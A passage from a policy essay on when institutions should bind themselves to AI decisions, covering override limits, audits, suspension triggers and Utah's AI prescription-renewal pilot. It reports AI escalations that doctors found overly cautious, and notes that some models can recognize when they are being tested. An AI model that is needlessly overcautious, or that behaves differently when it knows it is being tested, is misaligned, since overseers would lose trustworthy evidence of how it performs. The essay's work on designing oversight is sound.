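How much protection the arbitrator's review offers depends on how the arbitrator uses the AI's draft. An arbitrator who reads the documents before the draft could catch errors that one who starts from the AI's reasoning would miss. Arbitration is mostly private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often arbitrators change the drafts or whether the changes improve them. The Association could publish how often drafts are changed without revealing anything about a dispute. To test whether the changes are improvements, it could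 have other arbitrators judge a sample of drafts and final awards without knowing which was which.

### What separated the cases that worked

The collision rule and the residency match have worked best, though pilots' compliance is poor and doctors dispute the match's effect on pay. The cases differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Case | Time available | Who else relies on the result | How errors come to light | Whom the commitment serves | Way out |
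|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings | Seconds | The other aircraft | Radar and flight data | Everyone on both aircraft | Pilot may decline if following is unsafe |
| Residency match | Months | Thousands of applicants and programs | Complaints and waiver requests | Both sides, though perhaps not equally | Waiver from the organizers |
| UnitedHealth's tool, as alleged | Days | Few people besides the patient and her family | Appeals, which few patients file | The insurer | Staff discretion, at a risk to their jobs |
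| The DAO | None, as payments were automatic | All investors | Public record of payments | Investors, until the attack | None in the terms |
| AI arbitrator | Days or weeks | The two parties | Mostly in private | Both parties, before they know who wins | Human arbitrator may revise the draft |

The collision rule leaves little to discussion partly because a crew with 35 seconds can't settle whether the controller or the system has better information. But a commitment can be good even when decisions aren't urgent, as with the match, which has months to spare. At The DAO, speed made things worse, because the program paid the attacker before anyone could object.

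Good feedback isn't enough unless someone can act on it. Everyone could see The DAO losing money, but nobody had the authority to stop it. UnitedHealth may have had the opposite problem with its tool, because staff could have corrected a bad prediction but the company would rarely have learned that it was bad. Aircraft collision avoidance has had both feedback and the authority to act on it. Investigators could reconstruct what went wrong at Überlingen, and regulators could then change the rule and the software.

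Shared interests matter most where the affected person can't see or contest the decision. Pilots have a strong reason to want TCAS to be right, because they are on the aircraft. An insurer saves money when a tool underestimates how long a patient needs care, and the patient bears the harm. An accurate tool could serve both, but the insurer has less reason to look for errors in its own favor, so someone else would have to look for them.

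The two successful commitments also differ in who can grant exceptions. The pilot decides for herself whether an instruction is unsafe, because nobody else could answer in time. Programs and applicants in the match have time to ask, so the organizers decide, and neither side can grant itself an exception. For decisions that can wait a day, a hospital could copy the match by sending disputed cases to a doctor with no stake in the outcome.

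The collision rule and the match are most clearly alike in that both solve coordination problems, which limits how far they support binding commitments to AI. A pilot's decision to descend can be sensible on its own and still cause a fatal collision if the other aircraft descends too. The match has no right answer for an override to improve on, and its value comes from everyone accepting the same result. Neither commitment depends on the machine judging each case better than people would. Coordination matters much less for a bail decision or a diagnosis, so the argument for binding has to rest mainly on the machine's accuracy. The two cases here that involve AI don't yet provide evidence of that accuracy.

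## What arrangements lie between free override and no override?

The collision rule and the residency match both allow some departures. An institution that wants to stop bad overrides of an AI can likewise restrict overrides without banning them all. Each restriction stops some bad overrides and lets others through, so the right choice depends on which mistakes the institution's staff make.

### Written reasons and second opinions

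The mildest restriction is to make people write down why they disagree with the AI before overriding it. The extra few minutes should discourage overrides made out of habit or annoyance, but they won't stop someone who is sincerely wrong. A bail judge who detains a man because he has no phone number can sincerely give that as the reason, even though lacking one hardly predicts misconduct.

Doctors' reasons for overriding the AI become more useful once there are enough to compare with outcomes. A hospital might find that doctors who cite something the patient told them are usually right, while those who cite their general experience usually aren't. It could then stop accepting general experience as a reason. But only disagreement requires paperwork, which gives a tired doctor who suspects the AI is wrong one more reason to accept its decision. The rule may therefore make automation bias worse.

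A stricter arrangement requires a second person to approve an override, as Allegheny County does before staff skip a mandatory investigation. A supervisor may catch a colleague's mistake or favoritism, but she must be very good at telling right overrides from wrong ones for approval to work better than a ban. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors, and staff make 20 right overrides and 100 wrong ones. If a supervisor approves 80% of the right overrides and 30% of the wrong ones, 16 right and 30 wrong overrides go ahead. Total errors fall from 130 to 64, but a complete ban would reduce them to 50. If all errors are equally harmful, approval does less harm than a ban in this example only if she is more than five times as likely to approve a right override as a wrong one.

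She will find that harder if she hears only her colleague's side. A hospital could instead show her both answers without telling her which is the AI's. Even then, she sees only the cases that someone disputes, so she won't catch an AI error that her colleague accepted.

### A limited number of overrides

An institution could also ration overrides, for example by giving each caseworker five a month. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. A caseworker faces a series of decisions and can override the default in only some of them. Each time, she sees how much good an override would do (the gain, Δ) and either uses one or saves it.

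Two numbers describe her situation: the decisions left, τ, counting the present one, and the overrides left, k. Let V(τ, k) be the total benefit she can expect from that point if she chooses well. She should override when the gain is positive and

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is how much better off she would be in the remaining decisions if she still had the override.

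Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. Each decision offers a gain of 0 with probability 0.5, 10 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.1. If she saves the override, she can use it on the last decision, where the expected gain is

0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.

The threshold is therefore 14, so she should pass up a gain of 10 and use the override now only if the gain is 100. This policy yields 22.6 on average, compared with 21 if she takes the first gain of any size. With three decisions left and one override, the threshold rises to 22.6 because she has more chances to get the rare large gain.

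Now suppose that half of decisions offer a gain of 28 and the rest offer nothing. The average and the threshold are both still 14, but every positive gain now exceeds the threshold. She should use the override on the first decision that offers a gain, since no later gain can be larger. Waiting helps when a few gains are far larger than the rest. The overall size of the gains doesn't affect her choices, because if they were all ten times as large, the threshold would be too. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions and any number of decisions and overrides.

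In the model, an institution has no reason to impose a budget, because the gain from an override is never negative. The caseworker would do best with unlimited overrides, which would yield 28 over the two decisions. Pokharel and colleagues take the limit as given, because housing places and managers' patience run out. They also assume that she can tell what each override is worth, but a caseworker who thinks every disagreement is worth 100 will use her override on the first one.

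A budget therefore curbs excessive overriding, but it doesn't help people choose which decisions to override. If the staff in the earlier example could make only 12 overrides and picked no better than before, 2 would be right and 10 wrong. That would leave 58 errors, far below 130 but still above the 50 under a ban. A budget can also run out just before the one case where an override would have prevented a disaster.

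The paper compares the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no algorithm and no formal budget. The researchers fitted a simple decision tree to the actual placements, treated its predictions as the default, and counted every departure from them as an override. When the tree predicted transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send the household to a shelter instead if more households than usual had left transitional housing the week before. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than later in the working week.

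These patterns are consistent with people rationing their discretion, but they don't prove it, because Monday's cases may be harder after a weekend with few staff. The records also don't show whether the overrides helped anyone.

### Overrides in one direction

When one kind of error is much worse than the other, an institution can allow only the overrides that guard against the worse one. Spain's police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. It estimates the risk that she will suffer more violence. In the version used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. That version was a conventional statistical tool with a fixed list of risk factors.

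In at least one earlier case, officers lowered a woman's risk rating from the formula's "low" to "not appreciated" without looking further (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). In September 2020, a Spanish court ruled against the Interior Ministry because the police had protected her poorly. The upward-only rule either came later or didn't bind officers in practice. Spain introduced a successor, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect in July 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025).

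An upward-only rule prevents officers from dismissing a danger that the formula has found, but it doesn't make them notice one it has missed. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases, and concludes that the system was in effect making the decision. Keeping so many ratings would be reasonable if they were nearly always right, but a 2017 study described in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found them only moderately accurate. In pairs of one woman who suffered further violence and one who didn't, the formula scored the first higher between 66% and 80% of the time.

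Officers can also raise too many ratings. If the number of police stays the same, extra protection for one woman may leave less for another at greater risk. Because the rating depends on answers to a questionnaire, an officer who thinks it will be too high may also be able to lower it by changing the answers. An institution that restricts overrides of the output should check the inputs too.

### Overrides for people with a proven record

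Some people, like the best bail judges, override much better than others, so an institution might let only them do it, but it would first have to identify them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied software that looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged and others accepted nearly all of them, but that difference alone doesn't show which radiologists were better.

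Later scans don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right either. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't flag, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Even when outcomes are clear, a doctor can build a good override record by luck. Suppose 60 doctors each have a 50% chance of being right whenever they override, and each has made 20 overrides. About three of them will have been right at least 14 times by chance. A hospital that gave override rights to doctors with a 70% success rate would choose those three, though they are no better than their colleagues. The hospital would need at least 100 overrides from each doctor to distinguish one who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. A doctor who overrides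 twice a month would take more than four years to make that many, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

Doctors' credentials are a poor substitute for their track record. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicts which radiologists benefit from its help. Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well benefit more. This evidence concerns advice rather than the right to override, but it suggests that a hospital should test whether doctors know when they are likely to be wrong.

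Letting only an approved group override the AI stops the worst overriders, if the hospital can identify them. It doesn't stop good overriders from making mistakes, and it blocks a poor overrider who has noticed something important. Newcomers also can't build a track record if they are never allowed to override. A hospital could solve this by letting everyone record disagreements but acting only on those from the approved group.

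### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

The most restrictive arrangement short of a full ban on overrides lets the AI decide some cases alone and leaves the rest to people, perhaps without showing them the AI's answer.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the case for this with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help the radiologists.

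The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist sees a faint shadow and the AI reports a moderate chance of disease because of that shadow, she shouldn't become much more confident, but these radiologists often did.

Dividing the cases avoids both mistakes because nobody has to combine the two opinions. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the best division depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. At much higher costs, radiologists should be involved in up to 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. The most accurate division also saved about $4.90 of the roughly $10 cost of a radiologist's reading. These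 figures come from an image classifier published in 2019, and the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, which could be wrong.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tried divisions of this kind in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. The AI gave each statement a probability of being true. In the best division, people decided only the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69%.

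| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with AI advice | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements worked better than giving people advice on all of them, and advice on the uncertain ones added almost nothing. But the benefit of keeping people involved may not last. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division would be barely better than letting the AI decide everything.

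A division like this relies on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers could adjust GPT-4o's probabilities because they knew the right answers. If a system is confidently wrong because its data are missing, as in Allegheny County, no person will review the case. An institution could reduce this risk by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases.

People who divide the cases themselves tend to misjudge difficulty, and they may also be unable to tell some cases apart. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this second problem for a person who hands whole cases to an AI. A driver, for example, may hand over every trip on a familiar road without knowing that one of them involves a hidden hazard. She has to treat cases that look alike to her the same way, so she will hand over some she should have kept, or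 keep some she should have handed over.

The same model implies that the most accurate AI overall isn't always the best one to delegate to. If people never let a booking agent arrange business trips, its designer should make it as good as possible at personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business trips. Likewise, a hospital should compare AI products on the cases it plans to hand over.

### Will people still use the AI?

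Restrictions on overriding can also discourage people from using the AI. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports an experiment with 300 participants, who played sellers competing in pairs. One group set prices themselves. Another could hand pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, with no way to intervene. A third could adopt the same algorithm but override its price in any period. On average, 53% adopted the algorithm when it was binding, and adoption was 29 percentage points higher when participants could override it.

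The people who adopted the overridable version often ignored it. The algorithm had learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival who undercut it. When both sellers were bound to it, each earned 120 per period. When both adopted it but could override it, each earned about 69. Binding was better for sellers even after counting those who refused it: in the last game, prices averaged about 2.7 with the binding version and 2.2 with the overridable one. (They averaged 3.1 with no algorithm, so by then neither version was helping sellers, though customers benefited.)

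Dislike of losing control may explain only part of the lower adoption. Some sellers without the algorithm repeatedly undercut rivals who were bound to it, which left the bound sellers with about 21 per period, compared with 90 otherwise. A doctor who follows diagnostic software has no competitor to exploit her, so a ban on overrides might discourage her less.

The same trade-off appears in forecasting, even without competition. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* notes that participants adjusted the forecasts often, which lowered accuracy.

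A strict ban on overrides can prevent bad overrides and still leave an organization worse off if enough people stop using the AI. Suppose departments make 150 errors per 1,000 cases without the AI and 50 when bound to it. If 53% of them adopt a binding system, the average across all departments is 97 errors. If 82% adopt an overridable system and make 130 errors with it, the average is about 134, so the ban is better. But if they make only 70 errors with the overridable system, the average falls to about 84, and the ban is worse.

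This matters only where people can decline to use the AI, as Kentucky's judges could until 2017. A hospital that can't or won't make its doctors use dosing software could let them change a recommended dose by up to 5%. The doctors might then accept the software more readily, and most changes that small would do little harm. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to operate, the hospital could allow a limited number of overrides instead.

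## What evidence should start, suspend and end deference?

Any limit on overrides depends on the institution knowing which cases the AI handles well. The institution can't settle this once, when it buys the system, because patients, data and software change. It has to decide in advance what evidence will start, suspend or end the commitment.

### Drawing the boundary

Engineers use a standard concept, the operational design domain, to state where a self-driving car may act alone. It covers the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. A driverless taxi might be designed to drive only on mapped city streets in dry weather. If it starts to snow, the taxi has to stop somewhere safe or hand over control, even if it might have been able to keep driving safely.

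A competence boundary for decisions can follow the same pattern. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, it might look like this:

| What to specify | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the emergency department | Children's scans look different |
| Inputs | Scans from two named scanner models | Another scanner may produce images unlike those in the tests |
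| Software version | Release 4.2 with its current alert settings | An update may change which scans it flags |
| Conditions | First scan after a head injury | After surgery, expected blood can look like a new bleed |

Deference should extend no further than the tests did. If a hospital tried the software on 1,000 patients and only 20 were children, it knows very little about how well the software works for children, however good the overall result.

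Someone also has to notice when a case falls outside the scope of deference. The hospital can check a patient's age and the scanner model without using the AI. It shouldn't rely on the AI to flag unusual cases, because a system with missing data can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as in Allegheny County.

### The right comparison

An institution deciding whether to forbid overrides needs to compare the AI alone with the AI plus its staff's overrides, not with people working alone. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, doctors working alone make 80 errors, the AI alone makes 50, and the AI with doctors' overrides makes 40. Forbidding overrides would add ten errors, even though the AI alone makes fewer errors than the doctors alone.

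The two policies differ only in cases where someone would override, so the institution needs to study only those. It could let staff override as usual, then ask outside experts to judge each disagreement without telling them which answer was the AI's. If staff override 9% of 1,000 cases, the experts have 90 to judge, which is enough to estimate the share of overrides that were correct to within about ten percentage points. Where the stakes are low and outcomes are visible, the institution would do better to block some overrides at random, as the retailers did, because this doesn't rely on anyone's opinion.

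### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI fails in each case with probability r, independently of the other cases. Its chance of completing n cases without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n cases without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate ruled out |
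|---|---|
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

A clean record can also be luck. An AI that fails 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure. Requiring a perfect record over a longer test would often reject a more reliable AI, since one that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 cases. A longer test should allow a few errors, with the limit set beforehand.

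The formula also counts only the failures that reviewers find. If they catch half, 250 cases with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above 2.4%. And 250 requests from 100 patients are weaker evidence than 250 requests from 250 different patients, because whatever misleads the AI about a patient once may mislead it again.

A pilot of a few hundred or a few thousand cases may be enough to assess ordinary errors, but no pilot of practical size can show that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 cases. An institution worried about errors that rare has to exclude the cases where they could occur from the commitment or keep another safeguard for them.

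### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is a good test of these ideas because the state has published so much about it. For $4, Doctronic's AI will consider renewing any of about 190 drugs. It checks the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

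The contract, signed in October 2025 despite its title, is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterward.
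3. From then on the AI works alone, and physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on whether the 250 refers to decisions or patients. Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both report that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the figure as 250 patients, which matches the contract. The contract binds the company, so 250 patients is the right reading unless the state has since amended it.

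The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 patients with one request each would average about 28 per class. Even with no failures in 28 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. Requiring 250 decisions in each class would have been a much better test, especially for small, risky classes such as blood thinners.

Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the contract requires every case to be checked. With 1,000 cases, checking 10% could rule out only failure rates above 3%, while checking all of them could rule out rates above 0.3%.

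#### How often did doctors agree?

In May 2026, the state released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors thought 31% of those escalations were overly cautious.

The two reported figures for how often doctors agreed with the AI's renewals, 91% and 97%, are both correct. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first doctor agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the request. At least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases.

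The 91% is the better measure of agreement. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had objected to, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's renewals.

The state told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). That is a sensible benchmark, since we shouldn't expect an AI to agree with doctors more than they agree with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each request on the information that the AI had gathered. A blood test missing from the file could mislead both the AI and the reviewer. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who make the same point about the AI's escalation rules, which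 "cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The published figures also allow a rough comparison between AI alone and AI with overrides. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor delayed nine. The second doctor sided with the AI in about six of those and with the first doctor in about three. If the second doctor was right, about a third of the delays were justified. By the break-even rule, the review is worth keeping if an unsafe renewal does more than twice as much harm as a needless delay. That seems likely for a blood thinner and doubtful for an allergy pill. The calculation leaves out the cost of having doctors read the other 91 requests.

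#### The dispute over suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed the April 20 letter calling for suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician still reviewed every renewal. It added that it kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the system missed its safety benchmarks. The board, which is only advisory, ratified its letter unanimously on May 21 and voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

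The state's reply was reasonable while doctors checked every renewal, but the state can't give it once they stop. For the benchmarks the state mentioned, the contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no figure at which the pilot must advance, pause or end. The board and the state could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same 91% agreement rate, and neither could show that the other had broken the contract.

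The criticism did change the competence boundary. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. For blood thinners, it called for screening questions about bleeding before each refill, recent lab results on file and regular visits to a physician. The office decided against requiring access to every patient's medical records, because that would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, and proposed encouraging patients to share them instead.

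The memorandum defends the existing drug list partly by saying that the list already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Yet it requests lab results for several drugs that were on the list. Nonalgorithmic names two more that need blood tests, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. If the state had specified the AI's inputs for each drug at the start, it would have found these gaps before any patient encountered them.

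#### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic's reports to the state cover 2,317 refill requests from January through September 2026. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22, according to Nonalgorithmic. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the requests, about a quarter at most, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the spring. The 72% probably leaves out requests that ended before the AI made any recommendation.

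In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, which number fewer than 600, the rate is more than 2%. The company reports no adverse events, and a safety concern is not an injury, but this rate is too high to call the record clean. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so until at least then a doctor had checked even the renewals credited to the AI. Reaching 250 patients isn't enough to move to the next phase, because the state also wants to see "consistent safety". The pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that rate it would need more than 37 years to reach 30,000.

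Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Otherwise it lasts 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The first term ran out in October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended it. If the agreement ends, Doctronic loses its protection from licensing enforcement, and patients go back to renewing through a doctor. Utah can therefore withdraw the whole system and fall back on doctors, but it has not stated what would trigger a withdrawal.

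### Checking the AI after people stop deciding

An institution that defers completely no longer learns what people would have decided, so it has to exempt some cases from the commitment for measurement. A hospital could send a random 2% of requests to a doctor who decides without seeing the AI's answer. It could also audit a random sample of the AI's decisions after they take effect. The auditors need to check the original records or phone the patient, because if they read only the AI's summary, they will miss whatever the AI missed. They should sample refusals as well as approvals, since a patient who is wrongly refused may give up.

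Suppose the hospital audits 300 decisions a month and suspends deference if the auditors find five or more errors. Assuming that they recognize every error in their sample, the trigger works as follows:

| True error rate | Chance that the trigger fires in a given month |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 3% | 95% |

If 0.5% is acceptable and 2% is not, this is a fairly good test. It has a 72% chance of catching a rise to 2% within one month and a 92% chance within two. But an AI that stays at 0.5% all year still has about a 20% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. One bad month should therefore lead to an investigation and a temporary return to human review, rather than to scrapping the system.

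If the AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, a rise in its error rate from 0.5% to 2% means 150 extra errors a month, or about 210 on average before the alarm. The hospital can detect the rise sooner by auditing more cases or counting errors every week.

The number of audits matters far more than the percentage. Utah's third phase calls for reviews of 5 to 10% of renewals each month. At the early 2026 pace of fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, that would mean at most seven reviews. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, seven reviews would have about a 13% chance of including at least one error. A low-volume program should keep reviewing all or nearly all decisions until it grows.

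Random audits are also nearly useless for catching very rare errors. With 300 audits a month, a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases would turn up about once every three years. For serious harm, the hospital needs a second trigger that doesn't depend on sampling, such as suspending deference for a kind of case after a single confirmed death or severe injury. Complaints and reports from pharmacists can alert the hospital to such harm. The auditors can also sample the riskiest categories more heavily, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate.

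### Starting again, expiring and updating

Starting deference should require more evidence than continuing it. If a hospital used the same threshold for both, deference to an AI whose error rate was close to that threshold would start and stop by chance, and staff would not know from one month to the next whether the AI or a person was deciding.

After a suspension, the hospital might ask for 1,000 new cases, in which the AI answers but a person decides, and allow no more than five errors. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass about 62% of the time. At 1% it would pass about 7% of the time, and at 2% almost never. The test would therefore fail a good system more than a third of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well people manage until the AI passes. In a rural county with few doctors, months without the AI could do more harm than the errors that caused the suspension,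 which would justify an easier test.

An expiry date covers problems that no trigger anticipates, because those who want to continue a commitment must make the case for it, rather than leaving its critics to persuade the institution to act. The term has to be long enough to gather the evidence needed to decide whether to extend the commitment. Utah's first 12-month term began in October 2025, but the service didn't launch until January 2026 and had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. An institution that wants 3,000 audited cases before it extends a commitment should first work out how long they will take to collect.

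Updates are a harder problem because they can suddenly make old evidence irrelevant. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors substantially change a system after a customer has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again (TechTarget). Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs, because doctors found many of its escalations too cautious. The state's AI office has said it is in no hurry for this to happen. A less cautious version would approve the kinds of requests that the current one sends to doctors, so the 91% agreement rate would be weak evidence about the new version. The contract provides for regular updates but doesn't require a new version to go back to the first phase.

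Full re-testing after every small update would be too slow. A faster approach is to run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examine only those where their answers differ. If they differ on 2% of 5,000 cases, experts have 100 to judge. A small difference in well-understood cases might justify going ahead with extra audits, and a large one should return the system to human review. The vendor must not see the stored cases, since it could train on them. Good results on these cases still need confirmation in real use because some models can recognize when they are being tested.

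### Updating continuously with Bayes' rule

Fixed tests and monthly counts discard information. Four errors in one month and four in the next never set off the trigger above, though together they are worrying. A Bayesian delegation policy updates its estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong after every checked case, and lets the AI decide whenever that is expected to cause less harm than allowing human overrides. It can account for the stakes in each kind of case and use results for one drug class to inform the estimate for a similar one, which would help with classes that have only 28 cases.

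The main difficulty with a Bayesian test is choosing the starting assumption. Suppose a hospital will defer to an AI once it is 95% sure that the AI's error rate is below 1%. If it starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, then after 250 cases without an error it is only 92% sure and can't yet defer. If it also counts 100 error-free cases from the vendor's own trials, it is 97% sure and can defer immediately. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. A hospital would have to decide how much those visits count as evidence about renewing blood-pressure pills, and that decision could determine whether it defers before the pilot has even begun.

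A running estimate can also react too slowly. Suppose the AI has made 25 errors in 5,000 checked cases, an error rate of 0.5%, and an update then raises its true error rate to 2%. The next 300 checks find six errors. This sets off the monthly trigger, but the running estimate rises only to 0.58% (31 errors in 5,300 cases). The policy has to give old evidence less weight, especially at each update, and how much less is another judgment call.

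For these reasons, a Bayesian policy works better alongside simple triggers than in place of them. It is useful for deciding which categories of cases to add to the commitment and what to audit next. A count of recent errors is better for deciding when to stop deferring, partly because outsiders can check it. Either can be part of a binding commitment if the institution fixes the starting assumptions, the costs and the discounting in advance. Otherwise, managers could change them whenever they disliked a result, and the commitment would not bind them.

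### Who holds the trigger

The power to suspend the AI can become a power to override it. A department head who dislikes one decision could suspend the system, have a doctor decide the case, and switch the system back on the same day. She would have overruled a single decision while formally using system-level withdrawal.

Several rules make it difficult to use a suspension just to change one result. The trigger can depend on a count of audited errors, so that a single disputed case leads to suspension only if the auditors confirm serious harm. A suspension can also cover a whole category of cases and last at least a month. The staff whose overrides the commitment restricts should not be the ones who declare it, and those who do should have to publish the figures behind their decision. They also need the power to suspend the system early if they find a fault that the error count doesn't yet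 reflect, such as missing data, with the same minimum length and the same duty to explain.

An auditor who discovers that a patient is taking a dangerous combination of drugs has to get the prescription stopped, not just add it to the monthly total. This overrides a single decision, and the commitment should allow it through an explicit escape clause for confirmed serious errors that auditors can use and the original staff can't. Utah's contract allows much more overriding. Even in the third phase, a pharmacist can send any AI renewal to a physician, and a patient can ask for a physician's review at any point. By then, Utah would have automated most renewals without promising not to override them.

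Whoever has the power to suspend the system should also have little to gain from keeping it running. In Utah, Doctronic's physicians produced the agreement figures, and the AI office that set up the pilot decides whether it continues. The office says it has no stake in the company's success, but an agency that started an experiment may still be slow to end it. The medical board was willing to stop the pilot but lacked the power. The state has since taken some steps toward independence, and the health pilots it launched in October 2026 have outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Those evaluators would have more influence if the contracts stated which findings would oblige the state to suspend a pilot.

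## Does the law allow an institution to give up its override?

A body that makes a rule can usually repeal it. Kentucky's Supreme Court bound the state's trial judges to its bail protocol, but the court could rescind its own order. If an institution wants patients, borrowers or other institutions to believe that it won't override an AI, something other than its own rules has to hold it to the promise.

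| What holds the institution to its promise | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| An internal rule | The institution, whenever it likes |
| A statute | The legislature |
| A contract | Both parties together, or one party if it pays damages |
| A penalty, such as a forfeited deposit | The institution, by paying |
| A third party that controls exceptions | The third party |
| Software with no override function | Anyone who can replace the software or switch it off |

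A contract binds an institution only weakly, because courts usually make a party that breaks one pay for the loss instead of forcing it to do what it promised. A hospital that contracts with a vendor to follow the vendor's software can therefore usually still override it and pay damages, and the two can cancel the contract whenever both want to. The hospital also can't strengthen the commitment by agreeing to as large a payment as it likes, because English and American courts won't enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects. The residency match is harder to escape, since only the organizers can grant exceptions.

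An institution could get around even software that has no override function. Ethereum's users got around The DAO's code by changing the system it ran on, and a hospital would only have to buy another product.

### Legislatures and their successors

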